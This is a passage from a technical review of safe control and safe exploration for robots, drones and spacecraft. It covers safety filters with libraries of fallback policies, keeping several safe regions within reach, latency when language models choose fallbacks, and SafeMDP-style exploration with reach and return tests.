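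SafeSpace replaces the blending with one quadratic program for all the policies. Ong and colleagues assume for this version that the constraints are compatible and that checking sampled points is enough. They tested it on two simulated spacecraft. The first was a satellite with weak actuators that had to keep its heat shield within 80 degrees of a fixed direction. They used five safe regions, one around that direction and four around directions tilted 40 degrees from it. The nominal controller tried to follow a path that repeatedly crossed the 80-degree limit. The satellite stayed safe and followed the path up to the limit with all five regions, but could not get that close with only one.

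The second spacecraft orbited the asteroid Bennu. It had to stay outside an elliptical debris field and within 1,225 metres of the asteroid's centre, and its thrusters could accelerate it by only 0.00025 metres per second squared. Each of the four safe regions surrounded a circular orbit. The nominal controller was set to follow an elliptical orbit between 450 and 1,150 metres from the centre. Each simulation covered 5,000 seconds of flight.

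Ong and colleagues compared four filters, all of which kept the spacecraft safe. With one region and no simulation of recovery, the spacecraft could not approach the desired orbit. Four regions without simulation let it get closer by moving inwards from one region to the next. Simulating recovery to a single region improved the tracking further. With four regions and simulation, the spacecraft followed the desired orbit for a significant part of the mission. The paper shows the paths but gives no tracking errors, so the size of each improvement is hard to judge.

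The desired orbit never enters the debris field or exceeds the distance limit. It is also an ellipse with the asteroid at one focus, so at the right speed the spacecraft could follow it indefinitely with its engines off. The orbit is therefore a passive safe region, and the filter kept the spacecraft away from it for part of the mission only because nobody had listed it as one.

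## Choosing which safe region to keep within reach

A controller that plans its escape in advance has to choose a target region, and the best choice changes as the agent moves. Keeping the same target for too long prevents the agent from moving far from that region. But if the controller drops a target before another is within reach, a fault at that moment leaves the agent unable to get to any safe region.

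### Crossing a road

Sinha and colleagues had to solve this problem in their second drone test, in which the drone could land anywhere except on a road. The 2-metre-wide road split the ground into two safe regions. The drone had to fly from the right side to a point in the air beyond the left edge, and its camera could fail on the way.

The controller used *model predictive control*, which plans a short way ahead at every step, carries out only the first action, and then plans again. At each step it made two plans together, a nominal plan to fly toward the goal and a fallback plan to bring the drone to rest on the ground within 11 steps of 0.15 seconds each. Both plans had to begin with the same action, so if the camera failed just after that action, the drone could still follow the rest of the fallback plan.

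A single planning problem can cover both landing areas only if it includes yes-or-no variables, which usually make it much harder to solve. Sinha and colleagues instead solved the problem twice at every step, once for each side of the road, and used whichever feasible solution had the lower total penalty for distance from the goal and thrust used. At first the fallback plan ended on the right. The drone slowed as it approached the road, and the controller switched the target to the left only once it had found a feasible plan to cross the road and land there.

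As in the interval example with a gap, the switch requires a state from which the drone can reach both sides. If the road were too wide for such a state to exist, the drone would stay on the right forever.

For comparison, Sinha and colleagues ran a controller that searched for a fallback plan only after the camera had failed, and the aircraft crash-landed on the road. Both flights were simulations with a perfect fault alarm, so they illustrate how the method works but can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

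### A robot in a hospital corridor

The two sides of a road stay where they are, but in a busy corridor an escape route can open or close within seconds. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, describe a safety filter for such places. It has a library of fallback policies, such as braking, turning aside or entering a nearby room, and at every update it goes through four steps:

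1. It simulates each policy $\pi_i$ from the current state for a fixed time and records the smallest safety margin on the path, $H_i$.
2. It discards every policy whose margin is not positive, and every policy whose barrier condition no available action can satisfy.
3. For each remaining policy, it computes the volume of the set of actions that satisfy the condition,
$$A_i(x)=\big\{u\in U:\ \dot H_i(x,u)\ge-\alpha_i\big(H_i(x)\big)\big\}.$$
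4. It selects the policy with the largest volume and changes the nominal action as little as that policy's condition requires.

If step 2 rules out every policy, the robot follows the one with the largest margin, without any guarantee. The volume is easy to compute because the motor limits form a box and the barrier condition removes one slice of it. The simulations can run in parallel, and the filter solves only one quadratic program.

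The filter uses the policy it selects only to set a constraint, and the robot takes its nominal action whenever that action satisfies the constraint. A robot could therefore drive the length of a corridor past several open doors, always able to turn into a room, without entering any of them.

In the hospital test's 100 simulated cases, the robot had to reach a goal within 180 seconds among 50 moving people and two or three stretchers. The stretchers filled the usable width of the corridor and moved at 3.0 metres per second, while the robot's top speed was 2.85. The robot could not pass a stretcher or outrun one forever, and stopping in the corridor would leave it in the way, so its best option was to wait in a side room.

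The library contained the nominal controller, policies for stopping and reversing, 12 policies for driving in different directions, and policies for entering rooms, which the software generated for any doorway within reach. Each simulation covered 7.2 seconds.

| Filter | Fallback policies | Reached the goal | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | Retrace the route | 0% | 25 ms |
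| Policy barrier function | Retrace the route | 0% | 4 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | Retrace the route | 4% | 3 ms |
| gatekeeper | Retrace the route | 14% | 18 ms |
| Older multiple-backup filter, least intervention | Full library | 0% | 100 ms |
| Policy library, least intervention | Full library | 1% | 8 ms |
| Policy library, largest volume | Full library | 86% | 8 ms |

In 12 of the 100 cases, the largest-volume filter ended in a collision or found no permitted action, and in two the robot ran out of time.

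The last two rows are the most informative comparison because both filters used the same policies and the same kind of constraint, and differed only in how they selected a policy. The gap between 14% and 86% is harder to interpret because the four single-policy filters could only retreat along the route. Kim and colleagues gave none of them a room-entry policy, so some of the gap comes from having a better escape available, regardless of the selection rule.

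### Why least intervention failed

A least-intervention filter finds the permitted action closest to the nominal one under each policy, then selects the policy that needs the smallest change. According to Kim and colleagues, this favours continuing along the route until the stretchers are too close for the robot to get out of the way. They also observed that the rule tends to select more restrictive constraints, which leave the robot fewer actions if conditions change.

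Suppose the robot can accelerate along the corridor at anything from −1.7 to 1.7 metres per second squared, and its nominal controller outputs 1.5. To reach the next junction before a stretcher does, the robot has to accelerate at 1.0 or more. To turn into a room on the way, it must not exceed 1.2. Keeping the junction within reach requires no change to the nominal action but leaves a range only 0.7 wide, while keeping the room within reach requires a change of 0.3 and leaves a range of 2.9. Under least intervention, the robot chooses the junction. If a pedestrian then steps out and the robot has to brake, it won't reach the junction in time, and it may already have passed the room.

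The road-crossing controller also chose the feasible option with the lowest objective value. A poor choice could waste time but not make the drone unsafe, because every plan the controller considered ended with the drone on the ground, where it could stay. Kim and colleagues give a similar guarantee for a library in which every policy leads to a region where the robot can remain. They assume that each $H_i$ is a valid barrier function and that the dynamics and constraints don't change. The constraint the filter enforces then keeps the selected policy's margin positive, so that policy is still available at the next update. Their argument works for any selection rule, but the rule becomes critical for safety when the certificate expires or the surroundings change.

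Both happened in the hospital. If the robot retreats at full speed with a stretcher 10 metres behind it, the gap shrinks by 0.15 metres per second. The robot loses about 1.1 metres in 7.2 seconds, so the retreat passes the simulation, even though the stretcher would catch the robot after 67 seconds. A robot waiting in a room might be safe for much longer, but the filter doesn't check that either. It keeps 7.2 seconds of predicted safety within reach, which is less than the relaxed rule requires. Kim and colleagues accept this because a robot that discovers obstacles as it goes can rarely prove that a place will stay safe.

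The other simulations had more mixed results. The table shows how many of 100 runs ended in a collision or left the filter without a permitted action.

| Test | Best single-policy filter | Older multiple-backup filter, least intervention | Policy library, least intervention | Policy library, largest volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car meeting black ice and obstacles | 14 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| Drone in a warehouse, simplified dynamics | 68 | 85 | 82 | 0 |
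| Drone among 48 moving spheres, full dynamics | 1 | 84 | 16 | 0 |

On the icy road, the older least-intervention filter did as well as the largest-volume filter but took 494 milliseconds per decision instead of 6. With the full drone dynamics, a single policy of retracing the route failed once, while least intervention with 14 policies failed 16 times. More fallback policies therefore do not help if the filter chooses badly among them.

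The number of policies mattered too. In the warehouse, the largest-volume filter failed in 8 runs with four flight directions in its library and in none with 64. Kim and colleagues prove a condition under which a library is sufficient. If the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle and some manoeuvre stays at least half a metre clear of obstacles, the library contains a safe policy as long as it can match every possible manoeuvre to within less than half a metre. Narrower gaps therefore need a denser library. They also ran the filter on a wheeled robot among three walking people and on a real quadrotor with virtual obstacles. These trials show that the filter is fast enough for real machines, but there were too few to estimate a failure rate.

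### Other ways to choose

Least intervention interferes least with the task at each moment, but it can be slow because the filter must compute a corrected action for every candidate. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that a filter that samples 100 safe actions and picks the one closest to the nominal action takes about 220 milliseconds per step, compared with 43 for switching directly to a safe policy. The robot's control cycle allows only 50. The designer must also choose weights that set how much steering counts as the same change as a given amount of braking.

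The largest-volume rule can rank policies without such weights, because measuring torque in different units multiplies every volume by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the volume covers only what the robot can do in the next instant, not the region it will end up in, so a wide choice of actions now may still lead to a dead end. The largest volume can also alternate between two policies. If each leads to a lasting safe region, switching between them delays the robot but keeps it safe.

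Choosing the region with the shortest recovery time makes sense when the agent is already damaged, because a longer recovery leaves more time for another fault. Suppose a drone with a failing motor has a 0.1% chance per second of losing the motor completely. It has a 98.0% chance of reaching a landing site 20 seconds away and a 94.2% chance of reaching one 60 seconds away. If the far site is certain to be usable, the near one is the better choice only if its probability of being usable is above about 0.96. A rule based only on recovery time would choose the near site even if that probability were 0.5.

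People may also have preferences that these calculations leave out. They might rank an empty field above a school playground, even if the drone can reach the playground sooner and with more control to spare. A fixed ranking, like the fallback ladders described earlier, is easy to inspect, but if the controller applies it strictly at every step, the agent could turn back to keep its top-ranked region within reach. It is often better for the controller to keep any adequate region within reach during the task, and to use the ranking only when the agent has to leave the task.

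If the designer can estimate the probability that the agent will reach each region and be able to use it, the controller can choose the region with the highest probability. The relaxed rule limits this same probability. When it is unknown, recovery time and remaining control can substitute for it.

### When a region may be unusable

A region that was safe when the designer listed it may be full, flooded or on fire when the agent needs it. Suppose each region is usable when needed with probability 0.9, and regions fail independently. If the agent has two regions within reach, at least one is usable with probability $1-0.1^2=0.99$. With three, the probability is 0.999.

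It is a strong assumption that regions fail independently, because a storm can close every landing site in a city, and a broken camera rules out every site the drone needs it to find. In the table below, each region still fails 10% of the time, but a given share of those failures comes from a common cause that closes all the regions at once.

| Share of failures with a common cause | One region | Two regions | Three regions |
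|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.982 | 0.989 |
| 50% | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.950 |
| 100% | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

If each region is closed 10% of the time and only a tenth of those closures have a common cause, three regions are slightly worse than two independent ones. Adding more regions that share this cause cannot raise the probability that at least one is open above 0.99, because the common cause closes all of them 1% of the time. Adding a region that fails for different reasons is then more useful.

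The calculation also assumes that the agent learns a safe region is unavailable while it can still reach another. If a drone has to be directly above a site to see that it is blocked, the second site must be within reach from there, not just from where the drone made its choice. Two sites in opposite directions may therefore give little more protection than one, even if the drone could initially reach either.

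*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a real quadrotor that was supposed to land on a red box. Its alternatives were to land on a blue box or hover in a holding zone. When other quadrotors occupied both boxes, it went to the holding zone. A third box might also have been occupied, since the same traffic could reach all the boxes. Hovering does not require a free box, but the quadrotor can hover only until its battery runs out.

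### Keeping options open during a slow decision

In the quadrotor test, a large language model chose between the alternatives. Such a model can recognise dangers it was never programmed to detect, such as a landing site covered in burning debris, but it takes seconds to answer, and a moving drone may lose some of its options by then. Sinha and colleagues' solution, AESOP, pairs the slow model with a fast detector that compares the drone's observations with records of normal flights. The detector takes about 50 milliseconds when it uses a small language model. When it finds something unusual, it triggers the slow model, which either lets the drone continue or selects a safe region.

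The controller plans a route to each of several regions and makes all the routes begin in the same way. Let $u^i_{t+k}$ be the action planned for $k$ steps from now on the route to region $i$, and let $K$ be the largest number of steps the slow model may take. The plans must satisfy

$$u^i_{t+k}=u^j_{t+k}\qquad\text{for all regions } i,j \text{ and } k=0,\dots,K .$$

After an alarm, the drone follows the common part until the model returns an answer, then takes the branch to the chosen region. It usually slows down on the common part because it can still reach more places at a lower speed. Before an alarm, only the first action of these routes has to match the nominal plan, so the drone can keep working at nearly full speed.

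In simulation, Sinha and colleagues gave a drone four possible landing sites: two fields, a roof and a parking lot. At each step, the controller tried different combinations of at least two sites, out of eleven possible, and used the feasible one with the lowest objective value. Over 500 random scenarios, the drone always reached the site the model had chosen. A version of the 2023 controller, which kept fallback plans but allowed no time for the model to respond, succeeded in 23% of the scenarios, and a controller with no fallback plans succeeded in 15%.

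The 100% figure measures how often the drone reached the chosen site, regardless of whether the choice was right. In a separate test on written descriptions of unusual scenes, the best model called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones.

The proof guarantees that at least one safe region stays within reach during normal flight, but it does not guarantee two. After the drone takes one action, its old routes share one fewer upcoming action than the rule requires, and the controller may be unable to find new routes that share enough. A single route always meets the rule because it has no other route to match. If the alarm comes when only one route is left, the model's only options are to go to that region or carry on. In their simulated tests, however, Sinha and colleagues found that several simple regions stayed available throughout.

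The delay is a more serious limit. The simulations allowed the model 1.5 seconds to answer. On the real quadrotor's computer, a query to GPT-3.5 Turbo with step-by-step reasoning took 3.1 seconds on average, and one to GPT-4 took 18.9. At 2.5 metres per second, the drone's average speed in one of the simulations, it would cover about 4 metres in 1.5 seconds and 47 metres in 18.9. The common part has to allow for slow answers as well as average ones. For GPT-4, two standard deviations above the average is about 27 seconds, far beyond the simulation's planning horizon of 4 seconds, so a drone that must wait that long needs somewhere to hover.

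Newer systems can be just as slow. *HiMe* (2026), which describes a memory system for robots doing long tasks, reports planning times for three models. Each call includes searching the memory and writing a plan, which is more work than picking a region from a list.

| Model | Median time | Time that 99% of calls stay within |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, over a network | 38.6 s | 57.3 s |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, run locally | 6.8 s | 8.7 s |
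| Qwen3-VL-8B, run locally | 6.1 s | 11.3 s |

The smallest model has the shortest median time, but a designer choosing $K$ would do better with the 30B model because its slowest answers arrive sooner. One call in a hundred would still exceed the limit, so the controller needs a default region for late answers. Sinha and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

### Thinking before the alarm

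A robot can shorten the wait by doing the slow reasoning in advance. FORTRESS, the system in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), uses models that process images and text during normal operation to look for fallback goals, such as a roof where a drone could land, and to anticipate what might go wrong. When a monitor triggers an alarm, the robot only has to plan a path to one of these goals. By then the goals may be out of date, and they may also be less safe than a region that a designer has checked. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of methods for recognising unfamiliar situations, FORTRESS treats a new fallback as safe if it is not close to a known failure. This condition is weaker than requiring that the robot can stay there indefinitely.

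Some designs let the robot keep moving while the model runs. In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026), a fast planner steers a robot through city streets while a slower vision-language model takes one to two seconds to evaluate the planner's candidate paths. The evaluation then influences which path the robot takes, but it cannot help if all the candidates are bad. The driving system in *RAD-LAD* (2026) can produce a path at any time, and uses extra reasoning to improve it when time allows. Both designs ensure that the robot always has a path to follow. However, a path a few seconds long may not end anywhere safe, so to enforce the relaxed rule, a designer would still have to add a check that a safe region remains within reach.

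*AutoAgent0* (2026) adds checks to existing driving software, but they cover only the path, not where the car could stay afterwards. A rule-based verifier scores each proposed path for collisions, lane keeping and progress. If it rejects them all, a vision-language model picks a recovery manoeuvre, such as braking, reversing or passing an obstacle, and revises it until the verifier accepts it. In simulated tests with three different driving programs, this nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. In some cases, no manoeuvre passed and the car stopped.

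While its model is reasoning, a robot might hold still, repeat its last command or retreat. This is a basic design choice, but *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots and other agents that learn from their own experience, finds that designers rarely specify it.

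## Exploring when the hazards are not yet known

The filters and planners described so far need to know which nearby states are acceptable. A rover on unmapped ground must learn this as it explores, and one mistake may end its mission. It starts from a *safe seed*, the set of states known to be safe before exploration begins. From there it uses measurements to judge the surrounding ground, and it enters new ground only if it can get back to somewhere safe.

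### The Mars simulation

Moldovan and Abbeel tested their rule in 2012 on a simulated 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover had a height map made from orbit, with a typical error of at least 25 centimetres. It could also measure heights from a distance, with an error that grew by about one millimetre per metre, so its measurements were more accurate than the map out to about 250 metres. The rover explored for 15,000 steps, favouring moves that would improve the map most. The table shows the fall in the map's *entropy*, a measure of the total uncertainty about the heights.

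| Safety level | Fall in map uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

On the Mars terrain, the unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than at any of the three safety levels. A lower safety level gave a better map, and at level 1 the rover could not explore at all. Moldovan and Abbeel give one figure per level for this single terrain, so the differences might be larger or smaller elsewhere. They also found that the constraint increased the share of squares the agent uncovered in small, randomly generated grid worlds.

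The penalty for uncertain moves also makes the agent more cautious than its safety level requires. In one grid world, moving east had a 20% chance of leaving the agent with no way back. The penalty doubled the estimated risk to 40%, so the agent would move east only at a safety level of 0.6 or lower.

### A home state that moves with the rover

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety by the chance of returning to a fixed home state, but their algorithm resets the home state $s_0$ to the rover's current state at the start of every step. It therefore checks whether the rover could return to where it is now rather than to where it landed.

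At a safety level of 1, this makes no difference, because if the rover can certainly return from each position to the previous one, it can retrace its whole route to the landing site.

At lower safety levels, the separate checks no longer guarantee a return to the start. Suppose each step carries an independent 2% chance that the rover cannot climb back, and the rover does not find out which steps were bad. With a fixed home and a safety level of 0.98, it may take one such step, but a second would reduce its chance of getting home to 0.96. With a moving home, it may take the second step because the algorithm checks only the way back to the previous position. After 35 such steps, its chance of reaching the landing site is below one half, although every step passed the check. At a safety level of 0.70, two steps with a 30% risk each are enough to bring that chance below one half.

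A fixed home state would solve only part of the problem. If the rover learns after each step that it can still get back, its chance of getting home returns to 1, and the next check allows another 2% risk. To prevent this, the designer needs a risk budget that counts the risks already taken.

A moving home can also hide a failure. If the rover slides into a crater, the crater floor becomes its home at the next step, and staying there passes the check. With a fixed home, the failure would be obvious because no policy would pass. The Mars figures therefore measure how much the rover learned, not how often it could have driven back to its landing site. A helicopter's current state may be in mid-air, and being able to return there does not mean that it can land.

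A simple repair is to count reaching any safe region as success, as the relaxed rule does, and to keep those regions fixed while the rover moves. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a related option that limits the probability of leaving a predefined safe set, whereas the relaxed rule lets the agent leave as long as it can return.

### SafeMDP's three tests

SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, assumes that the agent knows where every action leads but not which states are dangerous. Each state has a safety value $r(s)$, such as the firmness of the ground, and is acceptable if this value is at least a threshold $h$. The agent can measure the value, with some error, only at states it visits.

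A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that predicts values at unvisited places from nearby measurements and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. SafeMDP uses it to calculate a lower bound $l_t(s)$ and an upper bound $u_t(s)$ on the safety value in round $t$. The algorithm also needs a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance. Let $\hat S_{t-1}$ be the set of states certified by the end of the previous round. A new state must pass three tests to join the set.

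The safety test uses measurements from certified states to judge their neighbours:

$$S_t=\{s:\ \exists s'\in\hat S_{t-1},\ \ l_t(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h\},$$

where $d(s,s')$ is the distance between the two states. Suppose the threshold is 0 and firmness changes by at most 0.2 per metre. If the firmness under the rover is at least 0.5, all ground within 2.5 metres is firm enough. On a grid of one-metre squares, the next two squares in each direction pass.

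The reach test requires that the agent can get to the state in one step from the certified set. If $f(s',a)$ is the state to which action $a$ leads from $s'$, the states that pass are

$$R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S_{t-1})=\hat S_{t-1}\cup\{s:\ \exists s'\in\hat S_{t-1},\,a,\ \ f(s',a)=s\}.$$

The return test requires a way back. For any target set $\bar S$, one step of it gives

$$R^{\text{ret}}(S_t,\bar S)=\bar S\cup\{s\in S_t:\ \exists a,\ f(s,a)\in\bar S\}.$$

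Repeating this step until nothing changes gives every state from which the agent can reach $\bar S$ by passing only through $S_t$. This is the growth algorithm for deterministic moves, with $S_t$ in place of the acceptable states. SafeMDP uses the previously certified set $\hat S_{t-1}$ as the target, but the operator works equally well with a union of safe regions.

The agent then looks for certified states where a measurement might enlarge the set, and picks the one whose safety value is most uncertain. It travels there by the shortest certified path, takes a measurement and starts the next round.

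As with a moving home, the return test covers only one round. Here, however, each certified state can reliably return to the seed by reaching the previous round's set, then the one before it, and so on. Every step holds as long as the confidence bounds are correct, and a single failure probability covers the bounds for every state and every round.

The paper proves that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never enters an unsafe state. After a finite number of measurements, the agent has also certified all the territory it could safely explore from the seed, up to a chosen accuracy. It needs more measurements if the safety value can change abruptly from one state to the next.

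In a test on Martian terrain, the rover explored an area of 120 by 70 metres divided into one-metre squares. It could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm used a limit of 25 as a precaution. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds. Without the return test, the rover quickly reached a state with no safe path to its next target. With a return test but no safety test, it crossed the rim of a crater and attempted an unsafe move. The designers used narrower confidence bounds than the proof requires for this experiment. They aimed for safety in each round separately and noted that Moldovan and Abbeel had done the same.

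Mapping the whole safe area is wasteful if the agent only needs to reach a goal. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents GoOSE, a method that lets an ordinary exploration algorithm propose targets and takes measurements only where they could help show that a target is safe. GoOSE keeps a pessimistic set of states that are safe even if every value is at its lower bound, and an optimistic set of states that might still prove safe. The agent moves only within the pessimistic set and takes its targets from the optimistic one. It gives up on any target it cannot show to be safe.

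*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) keeps SafeMDP's reach and return tests but replaces the Gaussian process, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. The new estimator averages nearby measurements and takes the same time to process each new one, however many came before. In tests on artificial grids and Martian terrain, it found nearly three times as many safe states as a method based on Gaussian processes, with no violations.

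### When the seed is several islands

SafeMDP requires a path within the seed from every seed state to every other. A single state where the agent can stay put meets this condition, but a seed made up of a plateau and a plain joined only by a one-way slope does not. The relaxed rule is meant for cases like the second, so it matters which parts of the proof need the condition.

The safety test depends only on measurements and distances, so it does not require the seed states to be connected. For the return argument, the paper's appendix proves that the agent can reach *some* seed state from every certified state through states that have passed the safety test, and that it can reach every certified state from *some* seed state. Neither proof assumes that the two seed states are the same or that a path joins them.

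The condition becomes necessary when the agent has to travel to its next measurement. SafeMDP chooses the most uncertain useful state anywhere in the certified set. If the seed includes an island the agent has never visited, that state is likely to be on the island, because the agent has no measurements there. If no certified path leads to the island, the algorithm cannot continue.

| Property | Connected seed | Several islands |
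|---|---|---|
| Certified states are acceptable, with high probability | Yes | Yes |
| The agent can get back to the seed from every certified state | Yes | Yes, but perhaps to a different island |
| The agent can remain in the seed indefinitely | Yes | Only if each island is control-invariant |
| The agent can travel between any two certified states | Yes | No |
| The agent eventually explores all the safely reachable territory | Yes | No |

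The relaxed rule needs the first three rows. A designer could keep the algorithm running by limiting its measurements to states that the agent can reach from its current state. The agent would then explore safely, but the order would matter. A rover that descends from the plateau to take one measurement can never return to finish its map, so it should complete all useful work on the plateau first.

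In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues study agents that do not know where their actions lead. They call a state safe if the agent can be sure of returning to the initial safe set, which for a drone might contain various hovering states. They assume that similar actions in similar states have similar results, so every observed move limits the possible outcomes of other moves. A state joins the safe set if it has an action whose possible outcomes all lie in the set.

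Bıyık and colleagues also assume that the agent knows a path between any two seed states. However, their algorithm skips any state without a known path, so if the seed states formed several disconnected islands, it would explore only what it could reach. Murali and colleagues assume only that all seed states are safe, but their algorithm takes the shortest certified path to the most uncertain state. If the seed states formed two disconnected islands, this assumption would hold, but such a path might not exist.

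### Vehicles that cannot stop on a square

On a grid, a rover moves one square at a time. A real car has momentum, so it may have to pass through a measurement point at speed and needs room to stop afterwards. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, therefore certify whole trips. They define

$$\mathcal R_T(X_s,X_e,S)$$

as all the states through which the system can pass on a trip of duration $T$ that starts in $X_s$, ends in $X_e$ and stays inside $S$ throughout. In each round the agent picks any point in this set where its uncertainty about the hazards is still above a chosen limit. It makes the trip, takes a measurement on the way and ends in the safe set.

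The safe set must be control-invariant, but it may grow as exploration proceeds. For example, it can include certified states in which a car is at rest. The car can then explore from one stopping place to the next without returning to its starting point each time. Exploration ends after a limited number of measurements, $n^*$, and takes at most $n^*(T+T_c)$, where $T_c$ is the longest time needed to travel between two points of the safe set.

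That last quantity shows that Prajapat and colleagues also require the safe set to be connected. The agent must be able to travel between any two points in the set through certified states, because the next trip may start somewhere other than where the last one ended. Their definition of a trip does not need this condition, since it allows the start and end sets to differ. A designer could let the start set $X_s$ contain only the vehicle's current state and let the end set $X_e$ be a union of disconnected regions. Every trip would still pass through certified states and end where the vehicle can stay, but the proof of full exploration would no longer apply.

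Full exploration can be impossible even with a single connected region. Prajapat and colleagues describe a pendulum that can turn only counter-clockwise, with an obstacle somewhere on its circle. The pendulum would have to approach the obstacle to detect it, and by then it could no longer avoid a collision. Their algorithm keeps the pendulum safe but leaves part of the circle unexplored. The guarantee of full exploration covers systems that can move a short way in any direction, including many cars, wheeled robots and drones.

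### When moves have random outcomes

If the wheels may slip, a rover heading for a certified square can end up on the one beside it. Shinde and colleagues handle the way back with the nested algorithm described earlier, and add a similar test for the way out. If $S$ is the certified set and $R$ the set of states with guaranteed return, a new state $x$ in $R$ passes the test if

$$\exists z\in S,\,a:\quad P(x\mid z,a)>0\ \ \text{and}\ \ P(R\mid z,a)=1 .$$

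The agent must have some chance of reaching $x$, and every other possible outcome of the same action must also have a guaranteed way back.

The method was tested in 80 trials on eight simulated maps. Each move took the robot to its target square only 35% of the time, and otherwise to one of two diagonal squares. The comparison method was a version of GoOSE that could replan when it detected that its next planned state was unsafe.

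| Method | Reached the goal | Entered an unsafe state | States explored on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE, which ignores random outcomes | 35% | 65% | 564 |
| Shinde and colleagues' method | 100% | 0% | 1,747 |

Shinde and colleagues drop the return test for continuous spaces. There, the robot reached the goal in 70% of 425 runs, entered an unsafe state in 7%, and did neither in the remaining 23%. When the method could accept lower confidence after running out of targets, successes rose to 88% and violations to 10%. They attribute the failures mainly to poor settings of the Gaussian process. The two experiments used different kinds of noise, so their results do not show how much harm came from dropping the return test.

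The grid version works better with several islands than SafeMDP does because its seed only has to be control-invariant, and a union of control-invariant islands always is. The return test would also accept a slide that ends on one of two islands at random. But the agent would still need a path to its next measurement, so the designer would have to limit the choice of targets here too.

### Separate groups of safe policies

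Some learning systems search for a better policy instead of mapping safe states. Safe policies, like safe states, can be separated by unsafe ones. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on the left or right, and its first safe policy steers left. If the car gradually changes its policy to steer right, at some point it will drive into the obstacle.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for this case. It draws many possible models of the car's dynamics and accepts a policy only if the policy's expected cost stays below a limit in all of them. After each episode, new data narrow the range of possible models, so the algorithm can accept more policies. It also requires each policy to yield a minimum amount of new information, and it stops when no safe policy can do so.

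Vignola and colleagues prove that the final policy is nearly as good as the best policy reachable, through a continuous path of safe policies, from those known to be safe at the start. If the car starts with a policy of passing on the left, the theorem does not guarantee that it will learn to pass on the right, even if that route is much faster.

The size of the safety margin can decide whether two groups are connected. Suppose the cost limit is 1 and the worst policy between left and right has an expected cost of 0.9. With a margin of 0.2, only policies with an expected cost of at most 0.8 count, so left and right are separate. With a margin of 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.95 and the two groups merge. The smaller margin requires more sampled models and more episodes. In the theorem's bound, halving the permitted error in the learned policy at least quadruples the number of episodes.

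The theorem sets a minimum, and the algorithm may do better because it considers all policies at once. If passing on the right is safe in every sampled model, the algorithm can switch straight to that policy without trying the dangerous ones in between. A rover at the edge of a canyon can't skip states this way, because it has to travel through each one on its way across.

The learner can switch because each episode starts afresh, usually after a person puts the car back. Vignola and colleagues say that such resets are difficult in practice and leave learning without them to future work. Their constraint limits the expected cost of an episode, so it does not ensure that the car can recover from every state it enters.

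In simulated tests with a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, the algorithm stayed within its cost limit throughout training, while a version that used only the average model exceeded it. A remote-controlled race car also improved its driving without exceeding the limit. It started with a policy learned from recorded drives and used an ensemble of neural networks, which the proof does not cover.

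### Why exploration alone does not reach the next island

A rover that explores from a single seed may be unable to reach another safe region for three reasons. The ground in between may be impassable. It may be safe, but with too little margin for the rover to establish that it is. Or the rover may be able to cross it in only one direction.

If the ground is impassable, the rover can reach the far side only by another route, and no method of inference can change that. Any calculation that used a measurement to certify the far side as safe would also certify everything closer, including the impassable strip.

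The rover can get stuck on ground that is safe to cross if the margin is small. With the earlier numbers, a firmness of 0.5 certifies the next two squares. If the firmness is only 0.15 everywhere, a measurement certifies the ground for 0.75 metres, which is less than the distance to the next square, so the rover stays where it is. A finer grid or a better estimate of $L$ might let it move again, but designating a safe region on the far side would not certify the ground in between.

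Naming regions helps most with one-way slopes. Suppose the slope from the plateau to the plain is firm, but the rover cannot climb it. If the plateau is the only seed, the return test excludes every square of the slope. More measurements from the plateau cannot change that, because the rover is already known to be unable to climb back. GoOSE would rule out the plain as a target from the start, since even its optimistic set contains only states from which the rover could return.

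If the designer adds the plain to the seed, the rover may descend, but only after every square of the slope has passed the safety test, because it cannot turn round to avoid a soft patch further down. The firmness at the plateau's edge therefore limits how long a slope the rover can descend.

| What the designer provides | Longest slope the rover may descend |
|---|---|
| The plateau as the only seed | None |
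| The plateau and the plain as seeds | 2 squares |
| Both seeds, and a firmness of at least 0.5 at the plain's edge | 4 squares |

The second and third rows differ because SafeMDP initially assumes only that a seed state meets the threshold, with no margin. It therefore certifies none of the ground around a plain it has not visited. If the designer also supplies a measurement from the plain's edge, SafeMDP certifies two squares of the slope from below.

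A rover that can measure from a distance, like the one in Moldovan and Abbeel's simulation, could certify a longer slope from the top and might see that the plain is level and sunlit. Under the strict rule, it would still have to stay on the plateau. Prajapat and colleagues allow new resting places to join the safe set only if the vehicle can also travel back from them, so the plain would not qualify. If the designer dropped that condition, the rover could add the plain, provided it could reliably recognise a safe region from images or other data.

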